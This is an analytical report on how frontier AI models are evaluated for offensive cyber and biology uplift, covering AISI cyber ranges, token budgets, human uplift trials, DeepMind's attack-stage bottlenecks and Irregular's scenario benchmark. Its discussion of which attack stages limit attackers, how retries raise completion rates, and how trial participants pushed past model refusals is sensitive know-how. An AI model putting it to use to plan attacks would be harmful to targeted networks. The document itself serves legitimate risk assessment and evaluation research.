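The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, accounting for 96 of the 220 total, so the seven failed runs averaged about 17.7. If all steps were equally hard, a model that finished three runs in ten would average only 12.4 steps in its failed runs. The harder steps may therefore come later in the chain.

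A single bottleneck would produce almost the same results. If step 19 worked 30% of the time and every other step always worked, 3 runs in 10 would finish, and the average run would complete (0.3 × 32) + (0.7 × 18) = 22.2 steps. Steps that gradually became harder could also give an average of 22.

The results for Opus 4.6 suggest the same thing. If all steps were equally difficult, it would need a 95.3% chance of success per step to average 16 steps, and it would finish about 22% of its runs. It finished none of its ten runs, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

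These are only hints, because ten runs are too few. If every step were equally hard, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 3.7 steps, so an average of 22 instead of 18.3 would not be surprising. The gap for the seven failed runs is larger, at 5.3 steps, but their average has a standard error of about 3.4 steps.

The calculation also assumes there are no side routes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the ranges as sequential attack chains, which supports that assumption but doesn't rule out shortcuts or steps completed out of order. If a run got stuck after step 12 of the main route but completed 6 steps on a side route, it would score 18. Runs like this would raise the average even though the main obstacle came early.

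Some runs may also have ended because they ran out of tokens. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. A run that used its last token at step 25 looks like a late failure, even if step 26 was easy. To find the bottleneck, an analyst would need to know where each run stopped and whether it had tokens left.

### Long single tasks and a 20-hour chain

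AISI measures time horizons with a separate suite of self-contained cyber tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. It timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it gives models only 2.5 million tokens per task. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure their horizons precisely because the two models almost never failed on the longest tasks.

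Six tasks in the suite take a human at least 8 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Yet neither model could reliably finish The Last Ones.

The extra hours alone don't explain the gap. Suppose a model's true success rate on 10-hour tasks is 90%, a cautious estimate for a model that never failed on the long ones. With a constant hazard, it would finish a 20-hour chain 81% of the time (0.9²). In ten runs, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of finishing 3 or fewer, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't fit. It would have about a 10% chance of finishing 6 or fewer, so the later version of Mythos Preview is a less clear case.

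Mythos Preview's results are harder to compare because AISI reports two versions and doesn't say which one solved the six long tasks. The right comparison could be with 3 completions in 10 or with 6 in 10. GPT-5.5 is better evidence because AISI reports only one version of it.

The token limits don't explain the gap either. The limit for a range run was 40 times the limit for a single task. Per hour of human work, the limit was 5 million tokens for The Last Ones and at most about 310,000 for a single task that takes a person 8 hours or more.

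A more likely explanation is that the suite tests particular skills in isolation, while in the range a model also has to decide what to do next and remember what it has already found. Similarly, *CyScenarioBench*, by the security company Irregular, notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors.

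Small risks of failure also add up over 32 steps. To finish 90% of runs, a system would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time. The 3 completions in 10 imply a per-step success rate of 96.3%. Short tests can't reliably distinguish these rates, since a system with a 96.3% chance of success on a task would still pass it five times out of five in 83% of cases.

Errors in the human times could explain some of the gap. The 20-hour figure is an estimate, and AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks. If the chain really took 40 hours, the calculation above would give a 66% chance of finishing it.

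AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons, because in May it had only two. That was too few to tell whether a model failed because the attack was long or because of something peculiar to that range.

### Tokens as room for retries

A larger token budget gives a system more chances to recover from a failed step, so AISI's token limit partly determines how many retries a run can include.

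Suppose each try at a step in a 32-step chain uses 1 million tokens and succeeds half the time. The system always notices a failure and tries again, and the tries are independent. It finishes if it gets 32 successes before its tokens run out.

| Token budget (millions) | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.0 | 0.01% |
| 50 | 25.0 | 3% |
| 60 | 29.3 | 35% |
| 80 | 31.9 | 97% |

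The system is equally capable in every row. Doubling its budget from 40 million to 80 million tokens raises the average number of steps completed by only 60%, but takes it from almost never finishing to almost always finishing. A tester who gave it 40 million tokens would see it stop around step 20 and might wrongly conclude that step 21 was too hard.

The Last Ones has a similar threshold. AISI found that no model could finish it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Some of those tokens go to the minimum work of exploring a network and reading what is there, not to retries.

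Extra tokens don't help if the system can't do a step at all. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean either that one step is too hard or that the model can't sustain its planning over a long attack. In the second case, more tokens might help if the model could use them to rebuild its plan.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of the five models they tested on The Last Ones were still improving as they approached the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average but short of all 32 steps, so it seems that some of its runs got stuck at a bottleneck and wouldn't have finished with a somewhat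 larger budget. This evidence comes from only five runs per model.

Models in the cyber tests learned whether they had completed the whole task, but got no feedback on partial progress. If a model made a mistake at step 9 that had no effect until step 20, it had to find the mistake itself and might use many tokens retrying the wrong step. Once the record became too long, the model worked from summaries of its earlier steps, which could make an old mistake harder to find.

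An attacker could also divide the tokens between several fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on five other sets of tasks by splitting the same total budget between ten shorter runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On TerminalBench, a set of practical computer tasks, this raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. But Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and newer models generally gained less from splitting. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens ten ways would leave each run with 10 million, well below the 30 million a model needs to finish.

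Full-length restarts would be more useful. If each run had a 30% chance of finishing, independently of the others, three runs would give a 66% chance that at least one finished. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, while 20 hours of human work would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. This suggests that money wouldn't limit the number of tries much, although $85 isn't the price of a successful attack, since Opus 4.6 never finished one. In a real network, detection might limit the number of tries, because defenders could respond after the first failed run.

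### Steps, hours and completions

The average number of steps completed counts every step equally, whether it takes a person five minutes or three hours. Adding up the hours a person would need for the completed steps gives longer steps more weight. Counting only full completions gives no credit for partial progress. A different system can therefore rank first on each measure.

Suppose the first 24 steps of a 32-step attack take 15 minutes each and the last 8 take 1 hour 45 minutes each, which again adds up to 20 hours. These are three imaginary systems:

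| What the system does | Average steps | Average human hours covered | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops after step 24 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| Stops after step 31 in half its runs and after step 8 in the rest | 19.5 | 10.1 | 0% |
| Finishes 30% of its runs and stops after step 8 in the rest | 15.2 | 7.4 | 30% |

The system that always stops after step 24 completes the most steps on average, but those steps account for less than a third of the attack's total hours of work. The system that sometimes reaches step 31 completes the most hours of work on average. Only the system with the lowest average number of steps ever finishes the attack.

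For a harm that requires every step, completions are the most relevant measure, but they stay at zero until a system is already dangerous. Average steps can give an earlier warning. Opus 4.6 had never finished The Last Ones, but its average of 16 steps showed that it could do much of the attack. Partial progress matters more if a person can take over where the AI system gets stuck. The system that always stops after step 24 would be very useful to an attacker who could do step 25.

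AISI doesn't give human times for each of the 32 steps in these posts, so they don't provide enough information to convert an average of 22 steps into hours. If every step took the same time, 22 steps would take 22/32 of the 20 hours, or 13.75 hours. The true figure is lower if the later steps are longer as well as harder.

### Results on a harder range

Models have since come close to finishing The Last Ones on average. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a harder range whose results AISI published in December 2026.

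Two newer OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run that reached its end: 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Results on single tasks gave little sign of such a large difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of its individual network-attack tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's tests aren't directly comparable with AISI's range, but a chain of steps can turn a small difference in reliability into a large one. A system with a 94% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps would complete them all only about 14% of the time.

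A total step time is harder to define for Zero Energy because AISI didn't plant a route through it. The models had to find their own, and two successful runs may have used different steps. An analyst adding up the human hours would first have to choose a route, and might choose one that no model took.

The AI running time doesn't replace that total. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models reached the same goal, so the running time depends on the model as well as the attack.

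These perfect scores don't mean that the models could break into any well-defended company. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a mistake in setting up the network gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to an attack. An attack that took 15 or 42 hours would give such a team that long to notice it.

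## Two trials in which people attempted a whole pathway with AI help

AI systems worked without people in AISI's cyber ranges, but in two trials published in 2026, people did the work and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI system for help. The researchers aimed to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's results that comes from access to an AI system. In both trials, they recorded success on whole sequences as well as on parts of them, so the results show whether help with a single step also makes people more likely to complete the whole pathway.

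### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet only, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone, with objectives but no instructions for reaching them.

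Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The main result was the share of people who completed all three, which was 5.2% (4 of 77) with AI and 6.6% (5 of 76) without it.

The AI group had a higher success rate on all five tasks except cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 people. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

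Novices gain far more from AI on separate computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and coding tasks, also with mid-2025 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. But 47 of the 57 typically did only one task each, so the study couldn't show how many people would have completed a series of tasks.

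### The limiting task

The limiting task in a sequence is the one the fewest people complete. These are the success rates for the core tasks, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% (42) | 68.8% (53) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% (14) | 15.6% (12) |
| Virus production | 11.8% (9) | 18.2% (14) |
| The three rates multiplied | 1.2% | 2.0% |
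| All three tasks, observed | 6.6% (5) | 5.2% (4) |

The limiting task was virus production for the internet group and cloning for the AI group. But people could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so its low success rate partly reflects failures at cell culture. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 9 of 42 people in the internet group (21%) and 14 of 53 in the AI group (26%) produced the virus. Each rate is higher than the same group's cloning rate, so cloning was the harder task in both groups among people who had the chance to try each one.

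*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the rates in the table predicts between two and three completions across both groups. There were nine. If the tasks were independent, that would happen by chance in only about one in a thousand trials.

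The three steps were not independent. Everyone who produced the virus had also succeeded at cell culture, so multiplying all three rates counts failure at cell culture twice. Multiplying only the cloning and virus rates predicts about four completions, still fewer than the actual nine. The remaining difference suggests that the same people tended to succeed at both. In the internet group, 5 of the 9 people who produced the virus also completed cloning, compared with 9 of the other 67. In the AI group, the figures were 4 of 14 and 8 of 63.

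Some participants were probably more able or more persistent. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture, and the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions rarely completed any of the core tasks. An analyst who multiplies average success rates treats every attacker as average, and so underestimates how many will complete every step.

Hong and colleagues had allowed for some of this when they planned the trial. Their pilot simulations gave success rates without AI of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, which multiply to 13%. They assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production, which raised the expected completion rate to 18.8%. Their figure for cell culture was almost exactly right, but they greatly overestimated success on the other two tasks. The actual completion rate was about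 a third of what they expected.

### Why help with cell culture hardly changed the result

AI access had its clearest effect on the task that most people could already do. The table below applies the same gain of 13.6 percentage points to each core task in turn. It starts from the internet group's results and assumes that completions rise in proportion to the success rate of the improved task.

| Task that improves | Success rate | Completions rise by a factor of | People completing all three (of 76) |
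|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% to 68.8% | 1.25 | 6.2 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% to 32.0% | 1.74 | 8.7 |
| Virus production | 11.8% to 25.4% | 2.15 | 10.7 |

The gain on cell culture adds only about one completion, which is too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Even one is probably an overestimate, because someone who succeeds at cell culture only with AI help is likely to be weaker than someone who would have succeeded anyway, and so less likely to manage the other tasks.

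Even if AI had enabled everyone to succeed at cell culture, at most 12 people in the AI group could have completed the pathway, because only 12 succeeded at cloning. When more people have living cells, more can attempt virus production, and the AI group did have more successes there, but that doesn't help with cloning.

Hong and colleagues set a partial goal for each task. In cloning, 22 people with AI reached that goal, compared with 18 without, but only 12 of the 22 completed the task, compared with 14 of the 18. When the researchers split four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. The exception was the final step of cloning, which a participant had to pass to complete the sequence.

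The records of what participants asked suggest a reason. People with AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than those without it, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates because the models often gave wrong answers. Novices usually can't recognize these errors, so starting sooner led to more attempts with the wrong materials.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a modest decrease in success as well as a large increase, though the model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

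Applying this estimate once for each task in the sequence would be a mistake. Three tasks would give 1.42³, or about 2.9 times as many completions, but the same model's direct estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The multiplied figure is above that interval. The effect of AI help varied from task to task, and the people it helped with one task were not necessarily able to do the next.

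### Attempts, deadlines and waiting

Participants could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks. Those with AI needed fewer attempts to succeed at the two easiest tasks. The median was 5 attempts with AI and 8 without for a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids, and 3 with AI and 4 without for cell culture. For the other three tasks, the median was 2 in both groups.

Half of the AI group had completed cell culture by day 31, and half of the internet group had done so by day 45. Hong and colleagues also compared average times, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full period of about 53 days. On that measure, the AI group was six days faster at cell culture. The averages for the complete core sequence were 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 days with it.

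However, this average could hardly have shown a difference in the core sequence. If all four people who completed it with AI had finished ten days sooner, their group's average would have fallen by only about half a day, because the other 73 people would still count as taking the full period. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so the time they took to complete a task doesn't measure how quickly they worked on it.

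Participants had to finish two branches of tasks by the deadline. In one, cell culture led to virus production, and cloning ran in parallel as the other. The two weeks that the AI group gained on cell culture could leave more time for virus production, but could help with cloning only if people spent fewer sessions on the first branch. In a real project, each task would use the product of the one before it, but Hong and colleagues separated the tasks and supplied what each one needed. A failure at cloning therefore didn't stop anyone from producing the virus, though it might outside the trial.

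Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory, or 156 hours. This is the time the researchers made available, not the summed time of the pathway. A skilled person might need much less, and most novices needed more. A real attacker also wouldn't face the eight-week limit. Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with another month, so the completion rates measure what novices can do by a deadline.

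Advice can't shorten every part of those eight weeks. Cells need time to grow, and participants who sent DNA for checking could wait up to 24 hours for the results. The researchers also fixed some of the dates. They released the last of the five tasks at session 23, which left at most 17 sessions, or 68 hours, to attempt it.

Waiting also limits how many retries fit before a deadline. Imagine that a participant has 20 days left for a task. Each attempt takes 2 days of work and 3 days of waiting, and has an independent 10% chance of success. The possible effects of AI advice are:

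| Effect of the advice | Days per attempt | Attempts in 20 days | Chance of success by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 34% |
| Halves the work | 4 | 5 | 41% |
| Removes the work entirely | 3 | 6 | 47% |
| Doubles each attempt's chance to 20% | 5 | 4 | 59% |

Doubling the chance that an attempt works helps more here than eliminating the work, because doing so still leaves the 3 days of waiting. Adding up the hours of work that AI saves would miss this, because the total would show a large saving in the third case and none in the fourth unless the analyst included the retries.

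### How far the laboratory result goes

The trial had only nine completions, too few to estimate small or moderate effects with much precision. The true effect of AI access on the core sequence could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which would roughly double the completion rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

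The result is still informative because many experts had expected a much larger effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it. They presumably know better than anyone how long each step takes, but they still misjudged how often novices would fail.

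The models tested are now old. After seeing the results, the same forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. Their first forecasts were poor, so these shouldn't carry much weight.

A trial of this kind also measures how well people use a model. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that the trial may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model and other developers may need months to build useful tools around it. In the trial, for example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so it is unclear how much better the group would have done with more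 practice.

### Three attack chains

RAND, a US research organisation, ran a similar trial of cyberattacks for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They recruited 157 people, some novices and some with a technical background. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that covered a simulated attack from start to finish.

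On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant. If novices made up half of the participants, each novice group would have had about 39 people, and an 18-point difference would be about seven people.

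The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, and did not help equally with every later question.

Early help of this kind can have a large effect on an easy chain and almost none on a hard one. For example, in a chain of five questions, AI might raise the success rate on the first from 40% to 80% and leave the rates on the other four unchanged.

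| Success rate on each of the four later questions | Completion without AI | Completion with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 52% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |

Completions double in both rows, but a trial would probably detect the 26-point gain in the first and miss the 2.5-point gain in the second. These invented rates show how the same help could produce a measurable gain on RAND's easiest chain but not on the others. Early uplift could still matter outside a trial, since doubling a small success rate among thousands of would-be attackers would produce many more successful attacks.

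AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was significant. These figures cover only the people who succeeded. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish who would otherwise have failed, the comparison understates the time it saved everyone else. An analyst who divided the summed time of a harder chain by 2.2 would predict a quicker attack, even though almost no novices could complete it.

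The models' safeguards reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore tested models with safeguards, used by people who weren't experts at getting around them.

### The same challenges with AI agents

RAND repeated the challenges a few months later with AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of advising a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

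Participants in the first study had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and almost none could solve the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve them in less than an hour.

The challenges had not changed, so a skilled person would have needed as long to solve them in 2026 as in 2025. The sum of the step times would have been the same in both years, as would the length of the critical path, so neither could have shown that novices were about to succeed. METR's time horizons did change, from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although the second estimate is very uncertain. An analyst can detect a change in feasibility from a total only by comparing it with such a horizon.

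Even that comparison combines two changes, because the models in RAND's later study were newer and also did the work themselves. A novice with a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the commands and recognise when something has gone wrong, and failing at any of these can end the attempt. An agent does most of this for the person. To separate the two causes, RAND would have had to test the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots.

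The AI system's longest unaided stretch also differed between the two studies. In the first, people used a chatbot and could step in after every answer, so the system never had to work alone for long. They could check every result but usually didn't know enough to correct it, and they didn't reach the end of the harder chains. In the follow-up, people did little except restart stuck programs, so each agent effectively worked unaided through a whole challenge.

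The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the first study's main results are completion rates for whole attack chains, while the follow-up reports that agents solved each individual challenge. Solving every challenge once does not show how often an agent would complete a full chain, so it can't replace the near-zero rates for people on the harder chains. One agent also used changes that a different model had already made to the target, which saved it time and money. None of the targets had a defender who could notice an attack and respond.

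The follow-up also shows that a trial of people using AI can reveal little about what AI can do alone. In late 2025, AI access made no significant difference to completion of RAND's chains, but by April 2026, agents could solve the challenges with almost no human help. Hong and colleagues similarly caution against using their laboratory result to estimate the worst that AI could enable. But an agent can't take over laboratory work as it did these challenges, because a person or a machine still has to handle the materials and the cells still take days to grow.

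## Assessing the limiting stage in Google DeepMind's attack chains

In the laboratory trial, AI access helped most with a task that most people could already do, so the number who finished the pathway hardly changed. An analyst could instead first identify the part of a pathway that holds attackers back, then test whether AI helps with it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025).

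Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the main cyber risk from AI is that it could drastically reduce the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot. To track this, they propose something like a consumer price index, in which analysts would re-estimate the resources needed for a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves.

### From 12,000 attempts to 50 challenges

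Rodriguez and colleagues started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They used these and other incident records to choose seven typical attacks, including phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), malware, and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it stops working). They divided attacks into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions on the target.

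To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used records of past breaches and a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts estimated what a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. For each stage, they gave a range of human-days and any direct expenses, such as hardware. The researchers converted the human-days to dollars at a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the estimated resources for the attack.

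| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

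The 13 attacks have 34 bottlenecks in total. Each attack has seven stages, so at least one stage must take a seventh or more of the resources. Every attack, however easy, therefore has a bottleneck under this definition.

SolarWinds accounts for most of the last stage's cost. Without it, the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If both averages cover every attack in the survey, the experts put that stage of SolarWinds at about $6.6 million, or roughly 26,500 hours of work if it was all labour. The ERA estimate for the whole attack was 64,000 hours. But the experts were estimating the cost of repeating a known attack, and probably left out some of the original trial and error.

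Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the skills these bottlenecks require. They used 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, usually by breaking into something, and could enter up to 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an idea that had failed.

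Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that the model they tested couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but that finding applies only to that model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges by November. That score doesn't show how reliable the model is, because a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would have about a 98% chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts.

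### Long, unreliable and scarce

The 10% rule is based on each step's share of the total time and expenses. It identifies the steps that take the most work, but a step can also be a bottleneck because it usually fails or because the attacker runs out of something the step requires.

Suppose an attacker spends 10 hours building a tool, which works 95% of the time, and then 1 hour on a break-in, which works 5% of the time. The break-in takes 9% of the total time, so the 10% rule would miss it. These are the effects of different kinds of AI help when the attacker gets only one try:

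| What AI changes | Total time (hours) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 4.75% |
| Halves the time to build the tool | 6 | 4.75% |
| Makes the tool work every time | 11 | 5% |
| Raises the break-in's chance to 50% | 11 | 47.5% |

Halving the duration of the longer step cuts the total time by 45% but doesn't change the chance of success. That chance rises tenfold if the break-in becomes more reliable, even though the total time stays the same.

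Counting retries can make the problem visible in the hours. If the attacker can repeat a failed break-in, the break-in takes 20 hours on average, about two-thirds of the new expected total. It would then meet the 10% threshold if the experts included failed attempts in their human-days, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't say whether the experts did. If every failure also exposes the tool, so that the attacker has to build another, the expected total is about 230 hours. The break-in would still fall below the threshold, because its 20 hours are only about 9% of that total and the rest goes into building tools. In their wider analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues do consider difficulty as well as time. For example, they list evading detection as a bottleneck for malware, and their tests measure success rates.

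The total hours may not reflect a shortage. If the same attacker has 100 suitable victims and can try each one only once, about five attacks will succeed, no matter how quickly the attacker works. If the only available money launderer can handle three payments a month, the attacker can collect from at most three victims a month.

### When help with every limiting step is enough

Shortages matter most to someone forecasting the number of attacks. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* makes such forecasts. It is part of *AI and Cybersecurity*, an early draft report prepared with a panel of security experts. The institute calls a step rate-limiting if it quickly gets harder as attackers do more of it. In *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, one of the panelists describes ransomware groups rushing to exploit a new flaw and running out of vulnerable victims within a couple of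 weeks.

The institute's rule is that an advance in AI will significantly increase the number of attacks if it meets three conditions:

- It helps with every rate-limiting step.
- No important reaction, such as retaliation or prosecution, holds attacks down.
- It doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

One of its examples is an application-level denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker ties up a website with realistic activity, such as filling in forms. The table gives the institute's judgments for attacks on many small victims.

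| Step | Rate-limiting? | AI that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Set up infrastructure | No | – |
| Take over machines to send traffic | Depends | A model at about GPT-4's level |
| Control those machines | No | – |
| Find victims and their contact details | Yes | An AI agent |
| Write an attack for each website | Yes | A model at about GPT-4's level |
| Collect payment | Depends | A GPT-4-level model or an agent |

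A GPT-4-level model could write the attacks, but someone would still have to find victims who were likely to pay. An agent could do both, so it would meet the first condition unless machines or payments were also scarce. The institute expects defences to improve gradually and the authorities to react only if attacks become much worse, so it forecasts more of these attacks as agents improve.

It predicts little growth in network-level attacks, which flood the victim's connection with generic data. AI might speed up much of the work, but it would do little to increase the supply of easily hijacked machines or profitable, unprotected victims.

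AI can greatly increase the number of attacks without helping with every rate-limiting step. Suppose one person works 20 days a month, spending 2 days finding each victim and 3 days writing each attack. That allows four attacks a month. If AI takes over the writing, the same person can make ten, even though finding each victim still takes 2 days. The rule that AI must help with every limiting step holds better when the supply of victims is fixed. If only six suitable victims appear each month, the attacker stops at six, and writing attacks even faster adds nothing. Once one limit is removed, the next still applies, as in the nuclear schedule, where a state that already had the material still needed 208 weeks.

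The institute considers Google DeepMind's analysis far more comprehensive than its own, but criticises it for omitting the balance between attack and defence and "softer" skills such as money laundering. DeepMind's seven stages end with the attacker's actions on the target, so laundering the proceeds has no obvious place in them. However, the institute's ratings are expert judgments unsupported by measured rates. They also concern the number of attacks, which matters less to a state that needs to break into one particular network.

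### Failures between stages

An analyst who finds the right bottleneck can still be wrong about the whole attack, because some failures appear only when a model has to combine several stages. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to catch these failures. Each scenario is based on an attack tree, a map of the possible routes and what each step requires. The model has to choose a route, keep track of what it has found and recover from its own mistakes, while simulated employees and security tools respond to its actions.

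Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 95% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying the rates gives a 77% chance of completing the attack. But if the model also has to make a decision between stages, and gets each of the four decisions right 80% of the time, the chance falls to 32%. Deciding which stolen password to try next, for example, might take a person only a minute, so such decisions would hardly affect the total time.

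In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed no scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all 22 medium and hard individual tasks at least once but only 7 of 11 scenarios. Irregular retested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside GPT-6 Astra, and the table uses those newer results.

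| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | Complete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

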